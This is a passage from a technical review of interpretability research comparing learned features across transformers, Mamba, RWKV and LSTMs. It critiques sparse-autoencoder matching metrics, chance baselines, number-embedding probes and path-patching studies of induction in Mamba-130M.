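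In the first preprint, the researchers attributed the lower values for RWKV to SAE training or unknown factors, and said they were not claiming that Mamba is more similar to a transformer than RWKV is. The same caution applies to the conference version, because the added directions make the low values more noticeable but don't explain them.

The RWKV results are in an appendix and easy to miss. *NinaXander* (2026), a paper on connecting language models of different architectures, describes the study as about Mamba and not the RWKV family. The evidence on RWKV is much more limited. It comes from one small model without its own controls, while the comparison with Mamba covers two model sizes, three text collections and several types of SAE.

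### Correlation and causal role

MPPC measures when features are active, but not how the model uses them. Pythia and Mamba could each have a feature for "cat" that is active on the same tokens, with a correlation of 1, even though Pythia might use it to predict "sat" while nothing in Mamba depends on it. Features that detect different things can also correlate because those things occur together, like the fur and dog-body detectors that Olah and colleagues warned about.

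Research on neurons shows how one could test for a causal role. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five GPT-2 models from different seeds at three points in training, and selected universal neurons with nearly the same method as Gurnee and colleagues. Between 4.7% and 5.7% of neurons qualified, depending on the point in training. When they set the outputs of these neurons to zero, the probabilities for the next token changed substantially, and the effect was by far the largest in the first layer.

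This suggests that correlation across models can pick out components that matter. But Nandan and colleagues also report that removing all the other neurons, about 94% of those in the MLPs, changed the predictions very little. It would be surprising if a model could do without so many neurons, so the result needs to be replicated independently. The test also shows only that universal neurons matter to the model that contains them, not that they have the same effect in each model. The same limit would apply to a test of features.

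A researcher could remove a pair of matched features, one from Pythia and one from Mamba, and check whether the probabilities of the same next tokens change. Wang and colleagues did not run this test. Their causal experiments instead examine how Mamba carries out induction.

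## Two 2026 feature comparisons that gave opposite answers

Two papers from 2026 also compared features in a transformer with those in Mamba, which belongs to a family of recurrent models called state-space models. Their headline figures are far apart. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) classifies 99.98% of Mamba's features as aligned with a feature in Pythia. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 5% of features are transferable between the architectures. Neither paper examines RWKV.

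Both groups used Mamba-130M, the model that Wang and colleagues had compared with Pythia-160M, so the choice of Mamba model cannot explain the gap. The gap probably comes from the definitions. The 99.98% is the share of features above a cut-off that Nagaraj and colleagues derived from the same results, and Mohan and colleagues do not define their 5%.

### Jaccard overlap

Nagaraj and colleagues ran Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of English Wikipedia, ten times as much text as Wang and colleagues used. They took residual stream activations from one layer near the middle of each model. For Pythia they used a public SAE with 32,768 features. They found no robust public SAE for the middle layers of Mamba, so they trained their own, with 12,288 features.

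They then reduced every activation to a yes or no. A feature counts as active on a token if its strength there is above zero, however slightly. For a Mamba feature $m$ and a Pythia feature $p$, the Jaccard overlap is

$$J(m,p)=\frac{\text{number of tokens on which both are active}}{\text{number of tokens on which at least one is active}}.$$

The overlap is 1 if the two features are active on exactly the same tokens and 0 if they are never active together. In the toy text from the previous section, "The cat saw the dog. The cat", a Pythia feature for "cat" is active on two tokens. A Mamba feature for "cat" is active on the same two, so their overlap is 1. A Mamba feature for animals is also active on "dog", so its overlap with the Pythia feature is 2/3. Nagaraj and colleagues paired each Mamba feature with the Pythia feature it overlapped most and called the two features twins.

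Jaccard overlap ignores activation strengths, which avoids one weakness of correlation. The two animal features in the toy text had a correlation of only 0.49, but their Jaccard overlap is 1 because both are active on all three animals and nowhere else.

The disadvantage of Jaccard overlap is that it counts a faint activation as much as a strong one. Suppose the Mamba feature for "cat" has strengths of 3 and 5 on the two cats, but also 0.1 on each of the other six tokens. Its correlation with the Pythia feature is still 0.96, but its Jaccard overlap falls from 1 to 2/8, or 0.25.

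### The cut-off behind the 99.98%

The best overlaps of the 12,288 Mamba features all lie between 0.2343 and 0.4116. Nagaraj and colleagues used this range to define their categories. They called a feature aligned if its best overlap was above 0.35. By this definition, 12,285 features were aligned, while two had best overlaps between 0.28 and 0.35 and one was below 0.25.

The share of aligned features would have been zero with a cut-off of 0.42 and 100% with a cut-off of 0.23. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds have no theoretical basis and recommend treating them as a description of the data until someone measures the overlap of random pairs. They are much less cautious when they conclude that the two models have "virtually identical latent geometries" for nearly all features.

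Two features with an overlap of 0.41 are far from identical. If they are active equally often, each is active on only 58% of the other's tokens. No feature scored higher, which is odd because Wang and colleagues found many nearly perfect matches, typically between features for a single token. Such features should have an overlap close to 1 if both SAEs contain them. Faint activations could be hiding such matches, as in the toy example, but Nagaraj and colleagues do not examine this.

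### The overlap to expect by chance

Nagaraj and colleagues do not report a chance level. The following calculation is not theirs, but it needs only the definition of the overlap. Suppose a Mamba feature is active on a share $p$ of all tokens, a Pythia feature is active on a share $q$, and the two have nothing to do with each other. They are then both active on a share $pq$ of tokens, and at least one is active on $p+q-pq$. The expected overlap on a long text is therefore

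$$J=\frac{pq}{p+q-pq}.$$

| Mamba feature active on | Pythia feature active on | Overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens | 1% of tokens | 0.005 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.05 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.25 |
| 52% | 52% | 0.35 |
| 40% | 80% | 0.36 |
| 40% | 100% | 0.40 |

Chance overlap is negligible for features that are rarely active, as SAE features should be. If two features were each active on 1% of tokens, an overlap of 0.35 would be about seventy times the chance level and good evidence of a real match. The same overlap would not be evidence of a match between features that are active very often.

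Searching for the best match makes this problem worse. For a given $p$, the formula's value rises with $q$, so the best unrelated match for any Mamba feature is the Pythia feature that is active most often. If Pythia's dictionary contained a feature active on every token, its overlap with each Mamba feature would equal that Mamba feature's firing rate. A Mamba feature active on 40% of tokens would then score at least 0.40 and count as aligned, whatever it responded to.

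Nagaraj and colleagues do not publish the firing rates, so the paper leaves it unclear which case applies. One argument against the chance explanation is that if every Mamba feature were active on 40% of tokens, the SAE would use about 4,900 features per token, which is hardly sparse. But the narrow range of the results is hard to explain otherwise. If the features were ordinary sparse ones, some would probably have a nearly perfect counterpart and others none. Instead, 12,285 of the 12,288 best overlaps fall within a band about 0.06 wide, which is what would happen if most Mamba features had similar, high firing rates and matched a few Pythia features that were almost always active.

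It would help to count how many different Pythia features serve as twins, because a small number would point to chance matches. It would also help to shift Mamba's activations by several thousand tokens relative to Pythia's and repeat the search, since the shift preserves the firing rates but breaks any real correspondence. The random pairs that Nagaraj and colleagues suggest would be less suitable on their own, because one random pair will usually overlap less than the best of 32,768.

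### The three features that did not align

Of the three features below the cut-off, the one with the lowest overlap is most active on the slashes in web addresses, and another responds to the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba needs such features to reset its recurrent state at document boundaries, because it cannot attend to distant positions. They did not test this, for example by removing one of the features and checking whether the state still changes at the boundary.

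The third is Mamba feature 4454, which activates on table timestamps, slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in a Spanish film title. Its Pythia counterpart appears to activate only on the line break after a timestamp in a table. Nagaraj and colleagues propose that attention lets Pythia give each of these patterns its own feature, while Mamba has to combine them to save space in its state.

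The overlap between these twins is 0.324, which does not fit well with the description of the Pythia feature. That overlap means the Pythia feature is active on at least 32% of the tokens where the Mamba feature is active. If the Pythia feature responded only to line breaks after timestamps, about a third of the Mamba feature's active tokens would have to be such line breaks. It seems more likely that both features are also faintly active on many other tokens. The paper shows only three of the strongest examples for each.

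The main limitation Nagaraj and colleagues discuss is that the dictionaries differ in size. The larger Pythia dictionary gives each Mamba feature more candidates, which could raise the best overlap. The smaller Mamba dictionary could also force unrelated patterns to share a feature, in which case the recurrent state would not be the cause. They reply that the patterns in feature 4454 belong together because they all concern boundaries and formatting. This is not convincing, because one of the patterns, capital letters in a Spanish title, concerns neither. They concede that their argument is qualitative and rests on one pair of features, and that only dictionaries of equal relative size would settle the question.

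The search also ran only from Mamba to Pythia, so it could find features that only Mamba has, but not features that Mamba lacks. Yet one of the paper's questions is whether a fixed-size state forces Mamba to discard certain concepts. At most 12,288 Pythia features can be the twin of a Mamba feature, so at least 20,480 have no role in the result, and these would include any concept that Mamba had lost.

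### Where the 5% comes from

Mohan and colleagues mainly study how to improve Mamba by amplifying selected activations. Their feature comparison takes up two sentences in an appendix. They report an "architectural equivalence" of 0.57 between Mamba and the transformer, an activation similarity of 0.78, and a functional similarity of 0.23, and they say that 5% of features are transferable. They do not define any of these measures or describe a test for whether a feature transfers. The 0.57 is not the average of the two similarities, which would be 0.505.

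The transformer is presumably GPT-2 Small, which the paper names as its transformer for comparisons. The paper describes it as trained on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, while Mamba was trained on the Pile. The two models also use different tokenizers. The universality hypothesis concerns networks trained on similar data, so some of the differences between these models may come from their training data or tokenizers rather than from attention. Pythia would have been a better choice because it shares Mamba's training data and tokenizer.

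It is also unclear what the 5% is a share of. The SAE in this study compresses activations from 768 numbers to 460 and then to 230, so it does not have a large dictionary. Mohan and colleagues compare it to a low-rank projection, a summary of the activations in fewer dimensions. They then apply a separate method that learns a dictionary of 512 items from the compressed activations. The 5% could mean about 12 features if it is a share of the 230 compressed numbers, 26 if of the 512 dictionary items, or 38 if of the 768 original dimensions. None of these three kinds of feature corresponds to those in Wang and colleagues' study, whose SAEs had 24,576 items each.

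The paper also reports a "universality score" of 78%, which is easy to confuse with the similarity of 0.78. Mohan and colleagues define universality as $U=\mu/(1+\sigma^2)$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of some measure over different inputs. The score is high if Mamba behaves consistently on narrative text, code and other kinds of input. It involves only one model, so it is not evidence for or against features being shared across models.

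If the names of the measures are taken literally, the figures suggest that features in the two models are active in similar places but affect the output differently. A functional similarity of 0.23 cannot support this conclusion, however, unless readers know which components Mohan and colleagues changed and which outputs they compared. If it holds, the result would be important and would not contradict Nagaraj and colleagues, who measured only where features are active. It would also fill a gap in Wang and colleagues, who did not test whether matched features have the same causal role.

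### Other comparisons with GPT-2 in the same paper

Mohan and colleagues give more detail on two other comparisons of the architectures, both about facts. In the first, they disabled activations related to factual knowledge and recorded the change in perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). They tested nine relations, such as the capital of a country. In Mamba, perplexity rose for all nine, for example from 40 to 231 for capitals. In GPT-2, it rose for two and fell for seven.

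Mohan and colleagues summarise the effect in Mamba as an increase of 394.1%, but their table shows that this is the increase for only one relation, which links a programme to its original network. The average over the nine relations is about 198%. This is still a large effect, but it does not necessarily mean that the architectures store facts differently. The researchers selected activations that vary with the step size, which determines how strongly each new token updates Mamba's state. GPT-2 has no step size, so the two interventions may not have been equivalent.

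The second comparison also uses Jaccard overlap, and it shows how much the chance level matters. Mohan and colleagues identified a set of dimensions involved in each fact, then measured how much these sets overlap within the same model. They found much higher overlaps in the last layer of Mamba than in that of GPT-2, and concluded that Mamba keeps its knowledge more consistent from layer to layer.

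The sets in Mamba are also much larger. The paper does not list their sizes, but two Mamba sets for the same relation share 483 dimensions on average and have an average overlap of 0.717. Together they therefore cover about $483/0.717=674$ dimensions, and each contains about $(483+674)/2=578$ of the 768 available. The formula for chance overlap then gives the last column below. All these estimates are rough because they start from averages.

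| Sets compared, last layer | Estimated size of each set | Reported overlap | Estimated chance overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, same relation | 578 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Mamba, different relations | 595 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| GPT-2, same relation | 138 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| GPT-2, different relations | 160 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Random sets of the same size would produce most of the overlap found in Mamba. The sets for related facts have less raw overlap in GPT-2 than in Mamba, but more overlap relative to chance.

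### Variation between SAEs

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs retrained on the same activations with a different seed share only some of their features, so both papers would need a seed control even with better definitions. Suppose 5% of features transfer between GPT-2 and Mamba. If only 10% transferred between two SAEs trained on the same GPT-2, most of the mismatch would come from the SAEs. If 90% did, the architecture or training data would be a more likely cause.

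Unlike Wang and colleagues, neither group reports a seed control. The two SAEs that Nagaraj and colleagues used also came from different sources, so they may differ in design and training text as well as size.

Neither group reports a baseline with untrained models either. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* shows that the features SAEs find in transformers with random weights tend to be simple ones, such as a feature for a single token.

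One possible explanation is that any given word occurs at only a few positions in the text, so features for single words could overlap almost perfectly even between an untrained Mamba and an untrained Pythia. Nagaraj and colleagues could have measured this effect by giving Pythia random weights, training a new SAE on it and counting how many Mamba features still had a match above 0.35.

### Comparing the arrangement of features

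Two SAEs might learn somewhat different features but arrange them in a similar way. For example, the directions for "king" and "queen" might be close together in both models and far from the direction for "March". *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* tests this idea in four steps:

1. The researchers run two models on the same text and pair each feature with the one in the other model that has the highest activation correlation.
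2. They discard pairs that are unlikely to stand for a shared concept. This removes features that respond mainly to spaces or punctuation, pairs with no word in common among their five strongest tokens, and cases where several features have the same match.
3. They take the direction of each remaining feature from the SAE's decoder and compare how the directions relate to each other in the two models.
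4. They shuffle the pairs at random and repeat the third step, to find out what score to expect by chance.

The third step is necessary because directions from different models cannot be compared directly. A direction in Pythia-70M has 512 numbers and one in Pythia-160M has 768, and even two models of the same size would use different coordinates. The distances between directions do not depend on the coordinates, so the researchers can compare those. One of their measures, representational similarity analysis (RSA), lists the distance between every pair of features in each model and checks whether the pairs are in the same order in both lists.

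For example, suppose these are the distances for three features:

| Distance between | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "king" and "queen" | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| "queen" and "March" | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| "king" and "March" | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The distances differ, but their order is the same, so the RSA score is 1. If the researchers had mistakenly paired "queen" in one model with "March" in the other, the order would be reversed and the score would be −1. So a high score over many features is unlikely unless most of the pairs are correct.

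The other measure, singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), first reduces each set of directions to the dimensions along which they vary most. It then finds the combinations of these dimensions that correlate most strongly across the pairs, and averages the correlations. It can detect that two arrangements match after rotation or stretching, even if the distances change.

One comparison of middle layers in the transformers Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B gave an SVCCA score of 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairs. The RSA score was only 0.195, though still far above the random score of 0.0004. The features are arranged similarly in some respects, but the order of the distances between them agrees only weakly. The researchers also compared groups of features for related concepts. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M, SVCCA gave 0.83 for emotions and 0.59 for words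 about time, while random pairings within the same groups gave 0.15 and 0.05.

These scores cover only the pairs kept after the second step, usually 20% to 30% of the total for the better SAEs. This selection can change the scores considerably. For one pair of layers in the Pythia models, removing cases where several features had the same match raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. The scores show that the well-matched features are arranged similarly in both models, but they provide little evidence about the rest.

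The method's results also depend on the SAE. When the researchers trained two SAEs on Pythia-70M with different seeds, the average SVCCA score between the same layers was 0.376, lower than the best scores between different models. They attribute the low score partly to training these SAEs on only 100 million tokens, compared with 8.2 billion for the public ones. For two SAEs on a one-layer transformer trained on children's stories, the score was 0.94 after filtering.

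As a control, they randomised all of Pythia-70M's weights except the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and compared the randomised model's features with those of the trained model. The random model's SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well, explaining 63% to 80% of the variance compared with 70% to 82% for the trained model, so reconstruction quality would not have shown that the weights were random. But only about 1% of the feature pairs passed the selection, and those pairs had very low SVCCA and RSA scores. The low pass rate is less striking than it looks, because only 2% to 4% of pairs passed on average in other experiments with the researchers' own SAEs, which had little training.

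*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* tested only transformers, although its conclusion refers to "varied LLM architectures." The method should also work for Pythia and Mamba, since they share a tokenizer and both have a residual stream. Comparing them this way would provide the random baseline missing from Nagaraj and colleagues. But two models could arrange their features in the same way and use them differently, so the comparison would not answer the question behind the 0.23 in Mohan and colleagues.

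## How different architectures represent numbers

Researchers can use numbers to compare architectures without an SAE. Many tokenizers have a single token for each small whole number, so each of these numbers has its own vector, or embedding, in the model. Researchers also know the numbers' properties, so they can test every model for the same one, such as whether its embeddings separate odd from even numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied one family of number features in transformers, recurrent models and classical word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector without a full language model. All of these systems had the same visible pattern, but some lacked the property it seems to indicate.

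### Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10

The features are periodic, meaning they rise and fall at regular intervals as one counts upwards. A feature that is high for even numbers and low for odd ones has period 2. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found strong components with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of many pretrained transformers. They also showed how GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned on addition, uses periodic features to add. For "Put together 15 and 93", features with long periods make answers near 108 more likely, and features with short periods make answers that are even or end in 8 more likely.

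The discrete Fourier transform finds such periods by comparing a list of values with waves of different lengths. For period 2 the wave is just +1, −1, +1, −1, so the comparison subtracts the total for odd numbers from the total for even ones. Suppose the list records how often each number occurs in a text, and that round numbers are more common:

| Last digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
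|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In every ten numbers, the even ones occur 9 times in total and the odd ones 7 times. This difference of 2 adds up to 200 after a thousand numbers. With a wave of period 4, the contributions cancel out every twenty numbers, so the total after a thousand is zero. A plot of these totals therefore has a spike at period 2 and nothing at period 4. It also has spikes at periods 5 and 10, although the only regularity in the counts is that numbers ending in 0 or 5 are more common.

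An embedding has many entries (1,024 in the models that Fu and colleagues trained), so the transform handles each entry separately and the squares of the results are added up. With $e(n)$ for the embedding of the number $n$, $N$ for how many numbers there are, $\nu$ for the frequency, which is one divided by the period, and $P(\nu)$ for the power at that frequency, the definitions are

$$P(\nu)=\frac1N\left(\Big\lVert\sum_n e(n)\cos(2\pi\nu n)\Big\rVert^2+\Big\lVert\sum_n e(n)\sin(2\pi\nu n)\Big\rVert^2\right),\qquad \Phi_T=\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}P(k/T).$$

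$\Phi_T$ is the total power at period $T$ and at the shorter periods that fit into $T$ a whole number of times. Fu and colleagues use "spectral convergence" to mean that different models have spikes at the same periods.

Number embeddings had spikes at 2, 5 and 10 in every language model examined. The transformers were GPT-2, GPT-OSS, Llama-3, Llama-4 and DeepSeek-V3, and the other language models were Mamba, Falcon-Mamba, xLSTM and Kimi-Linear. The word embeddings GloVe and FastText had the same spikes, and so did the raw frequencies of number tokens, which involve no model. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), round numbers, common dates and small integers dominate the numbers in training text. A spike in Mamba's embeddings may therefore reflect only how often each number occurs in human writing.

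In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) describe number representations as almost perfectly universal across the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families of transformers, partly because all eight models they compared have the same 63 strongest frequencies. Shared text statistics might explain much of that agreement. Their probing results are stronger evidence, because a probe based on sine waves recovered a number's exact value with over 90% accuracy in most of the cases they tested. However, *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that the embeddings of one transformer, OLMo 2 32B, deviate from the sine-wave pattern.

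### Reading remainders with a linear probe

The second test in *Convergent Evolution* checks whether a linear probe can recover $n \bmod T$, the remainder after dividing $n$ by $T$, from the embedding of $n$. For $T=2$ the remainder shows whether $n$ is odd or even, and for $T=10$ it is the last digit. The probe scores each possible remainder with a weighted sum of the embedding's entries and picks the highest-scoring one. It can succeed only if flat boundaries separate the groups of numbers with different remainders. Fu and colleagues call this separation geometric convergence.

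Guessing is right half the time for $T=2$ but only a tenth of the time for $T=10$. To make the results comparable, they use Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/T}{1-1/T}$$

Kappa is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect probe, and the values below are percentages. A kappa of 85 at $T=10$ means the probe gets about 87% of last digits right.

The researchers trained four models, most with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. One was a transformer. Two had a recurrent state: Mamba-2, a successor to Mamba, and Gated DeltaNet, which updates its state by a different rule. The fourth was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a much older type of recurrent network. The researchers trained the first three with two optimizers (methods of adjusting the weights during training), Muon and AdamW.

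| Model | Kappa at $T=10$, Muon | Kappa at $T=10$, AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | – | near 0 |

The transformer reached 96 at $T=2$. The LSTM stayed near chance for every $T$, although its spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. Word2vec and PPMI, two classical word embeddings trained on the same text, fell in between, with 29.3 and 27.1 at $T=10$.

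The LSTM's spectrum closely resembles that of the raw token frequencies, so its embeddings may contain little about a number beyond how common it is. *FoNE*, by Zhou, Fu and colleagues, describes it as a general problem that number embeddings reflect frequency more than numerical properties.

The LSTM and the transformer have similar spectra, but a probe can read a number's last digit from only one of them. Models with similar spectra can therefore encode different information about numbers.

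These probes read the embeddings before any layer has processed them, so attention and the recurrent state can influence the embeddings only through training. The similar scores of the transformer and Mamba-2 therefore show that both architectures can learn similar number vectors from the same text, but not that they process numbers in similar ways.

### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues prove that spikes are necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to succeed. A small example with $T=2$ shows why they are not sufficient. Suppose that each embedding is a single number,

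$$e(n)=A\,(n \bmod 2)+B\,\lfloor n/2\rfloor,$$

where $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ is half of $n$, rounded down. The first term separates odd from even, and the second grows with the size of the number. With $A=1$ and two different values of $B$, the embeddings are:

| $n$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $B=0.1$ | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| $B=10$ | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 | 30 | 31 |

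In both rows the odd numbers add up to 4 more than the even ones, so the spike is the same size, $\Phi_2=4^2/8=2$. In the first row, a boundary at 0.65 separates odd from even perfectly. In the second row, odd and even alternate along the line, so no single boundary can classify more than five of the eight correctly. With a thousand numbers alternating this way, the best boundary would classify 501 correctly, which is hardly better than guessing.

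The between-class scatter $S_B$ measures how far each class average lies from the overall average. The within-class scatter $S_W$ measures how far each number lies from its own class average. The class averages are 0.15 and 1.15 in the first row and 15 and 16 in the second, so $S_B$ is 0.25 in both. $S_W$ is 0.0125 in the first row and 125 in the second. A probe works well when $S_B$ is large compared with $S_W$.

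The core of the proof is an identity. Summed over all entries of the embedding, the between-class scatter equals the power of the spike divided by the number of numbers:

$$\operatorname{Tr}(S_B)=\Phi_T/N$$

In the example, this is $2/8=0.25$. The size of the spike therefore determines how far apart the class averages are, but it gives no information about how widely each class spreads around its average.

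The identity also explains why spikes are necessary. Without one, all the class averages are equal. Fu and colleagues conclude that no linear probe could then beat chance, which is slightly too strong. Suppose that three even numbers have the embeddings −1, −1 and 2, and three odd ones have 1, 1 and −2. Both classes average zero, but a boundary at zero still classifies four of the six correctly. Their conclusion mostly holds in practice, because logistic regression, a standard way to train such a probe, learns nothing when classes of equal size have the same average.

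Real embeddings have many dimensions, and spread within a class makes the classes harder to tell apart only along the directions that separate them. If the size of the number had its own axis in the example, the probe could ignore that axis and $B$ would not matter. Fu and colleagues therefore also compared the two kinds of scatter along the direction that best separates the classes. At $T=10$, the ratio of the two was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer.

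The LSTM probably fails because a probe fitted to some of the numbers does not work on the rest. This failure probably differs slightly from the one in the example, because with 1,024 entries per embedding and only about a thousand numbers, some linear classifier can separate almost any grouping of those numbers.

### What the training text contributes

To find out where the readable remainders come from, Fu and colleagues retrained the transformer after changing its text or limiting how much of it the model could use at once. The spikes survived every change, but the probe's score did not:

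| Change | Kappa at $T=10$ |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens instead of 1,024 | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers can interact | 53.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| No two numbers can interact | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers taken from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced at random | chance |

The last test replaced each number with a random one while keeping every number as common as before. The numbers were then unrelated to the words and numbers around them, yet the spikes remained. This confirms that how often each number occurs is enough to produce the spikes.

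Taking sequences of numbers from other documents preserves the order in which numbers tend to follow one another but breaks their connection with the surrounding words. The score drops sharply to 28.8, so this connection matters. The score also falls when the words stay the same but numbers cannot interact, so the connection isn't the only source of information. The transformer seems to combine several weak signals. These experiments used only the transformer, so it is unknown whether Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet depend on the same signals.

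Research on months and years also points to the text as the source of such structure. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. They prove that this regularity shapes the geometry of word embeddings and also find the predicted geometry in large language models. The arrangement persisted at moderate embedding sizes even after they removed every sentence containing two months. Numbers were less robust in the most comparable experiment by Fu and colleagues, where kappa fell from 85.4 to 45.0. The two tests are not equivalent, however, since months could keep their overall arrangement even if a probe made more mistakes.

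### Optimizers and residual connections

Among the three successful models, the transformer scores highest with Muon and Mamba-2 scores highest with AdamW. Changing the optimizer shifts the transformer's score by 13 points, more than the gap between the transformer and Mamba-2 under either optimizer. These results give little reason to think that attention is inherently better than a recurrent state for learning number embeddings.

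The LSTM's failure needs a different explanation. Its 12-layer and 4-layer versions both scored near chance, and Fu and colleagues conclude that the cause is the architecture, not a lack of capacity. But a smaller model that also fails cannot rule out a lack of capacity, and the 12-layer LSTM had only 101 million parameters outside its embeddings, compared with 185 to 189 million in the other models.

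A second experiment shows more convincingly that recurrence itself is not the obstacle. Adding residual connections to the 12-layer LSTM, so that each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, raised kappa to 85 at $T=2$ and 39 at $T=10$. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) supports this conclusion. It trained a recurrent network on addition modulo a fixed number, found periodic features in it, and showed by intervening on the weights that the network needs these features for high accuracy.

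The other three models all have residual connections, which may partly explain their success. Unlike the LSTM, they also have normalisation layers, which keep activations in a stable range. Some of the remaining gap may be because a deep LSTM of this kind is harder to train.

### Addition and the tokenizer

Transformers can also acquire readable remainders without training on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition alone. With numbers of up to nine digits, which the tokenizer split into tokens of up to three digits, kappa was nearly perfect for $T=2$, 5 and 10. With numbers up to 999, each a single token, kappa stayed near chance, and the spikes varied with the optimizer and the random seed.

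The proposed explanation is carrying. To add 123,456 and 700,789, the model has to add the last tokens, 456 and 789. The sum is 1,245, so it must write 245 and carry 1. The token it writes is the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,000, and 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000. When every number and every sum fits into a single token, the model doesn't need to compute this remainder. A further test on six-digit addition supports the explanation. A tokenizer that splits numbers into groups of three digits led to spikes and readable remainders, but one with single tokens for most six-digit numbers led to neither.

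The base of the number system also affects what models learn. Models trained on addition in base 15 learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15, while those trained in base 16 learned none. The researchers point out that 10 and 15, unlike 16, are each the product of two different primes, which lets a model split the problem into two smaller ones. This does not fully explain the result, because 2 divides 16, so the argument from carrying would suggest that a model should at least learn to separate odd from even in base 16.

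Fu and colleagues compare these results to convergent evolution in biology, where unrelated species develop similar traits under similar pressures. Training on text and training on multi-digit addition create different pressures but lead to the same kind of structure, so finding it in two models doesn't show that they acquired it in the same way.

### Larger models and the missing test of RWKV

The researchers also probed eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, including Mamba-2.8B and Falcon-Mamba-7B. All eight had a kappa above 98 for $T=2$, 5 and 10. Kappa varied much more for other values of $T$, but the variation did not separate transformers from Mamba models. At $T=3$, Mamba-2.8B scored 99.4 and Falcon-Mamba-7B 48.5, while the transformers ranged from chance for GPT-2 XL to 99.8 for Llama-3-8B.

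In one test, the researchers looked beyond the embeddings and probed the residual stream in a middle layer, at the last token of numbers up to 999,999. These numbers usually take two or three tokens. Mamba-2.8B scored 100 at $T=10$ and 98.7 at $T=1000$. The score at $T=10$ is little evidence of memory, because the last token already contains the last digit. The score at $T=1000$ is evidence of memory only when the last token has fewer than three digits, since the model must then retrieve the rest of the last three digits from earlier tokens.

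A model may not use a remainder even if it can be read from the model's representations. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of their transformers on six-digit and nine-digit addition, and the one trained on ordinary text learned faster than the one trained on text whose numbers had been randomly replaced. But the second model could learn nothing about numbers from its text except their frequencies, so it may have learned addition more slowly for reasons other than the missing remainders.

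Interventions give better evidence, and researchers have run them on transformers. Zhou and colleagues filtered periodic components out of GPT-2 XL and found that both long and short periods matter for correct sums. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) trained probes on addition in Llama, then altered the periodic features those probes had found so that they encoded a different number. This steered the model's answers on tasks about cyclic concepts, which the probes were not trained on. Fu and colleagues did not run a comparable test on Mamba or any other recurrent language model.

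They also did not test any RWKV model for spikes or readable remainders. An RWKV model trained on ordinary text would almost certainly have the spikes, since even raw token frequencies do. Its residual stream and the results for Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet make readable remainders likely too, but the LSTM result is a reason to check. This would be easy because the probe needs only a published model's embeddings.

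## Induction in pretrained Mamba and in RWKV

Transformers use induction heads to continue [A][B] ... [A] with [B]. Mamba has no attention heads but can also continue such sequences. Wang and colleagues traced how Mamba-130M does this and concluded that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. No comparable study of RWKV is known, so for RWKV there is only some behavioural evidence and a plausible hypothesis.

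### Three patching experiments on Mamba-130M

The experiments use random sequences in which the second [A] comes 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 tokens after the first, with 128 sequences for each condition. The researchers used path patching. They ran the model on the original (clean) sequence but replaced one activation with its value from a corrupted copy that differed in one token, such as [A][B′] ... [A]. They let the effect of this change spread only along chosen paths and kept all other activations at their clean values.

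In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", [A] is "cat" and [B] is "sat". The first experiment replaced the recurrent state just before the second [A], here after position 8, in one layer at a time. Replacing the state of layer 17 had by far the largest effect, lowering the logit of [B] by 8.1 to 10.2 on average, depending on the distance. A drop of 9 divides the odds of [B], relative to any token whose logit stays the same, by $e^9$, or about 8,100. Layer 20 had a much weaker effect, between 0.7 and 2.0, and most other layers had almost none.

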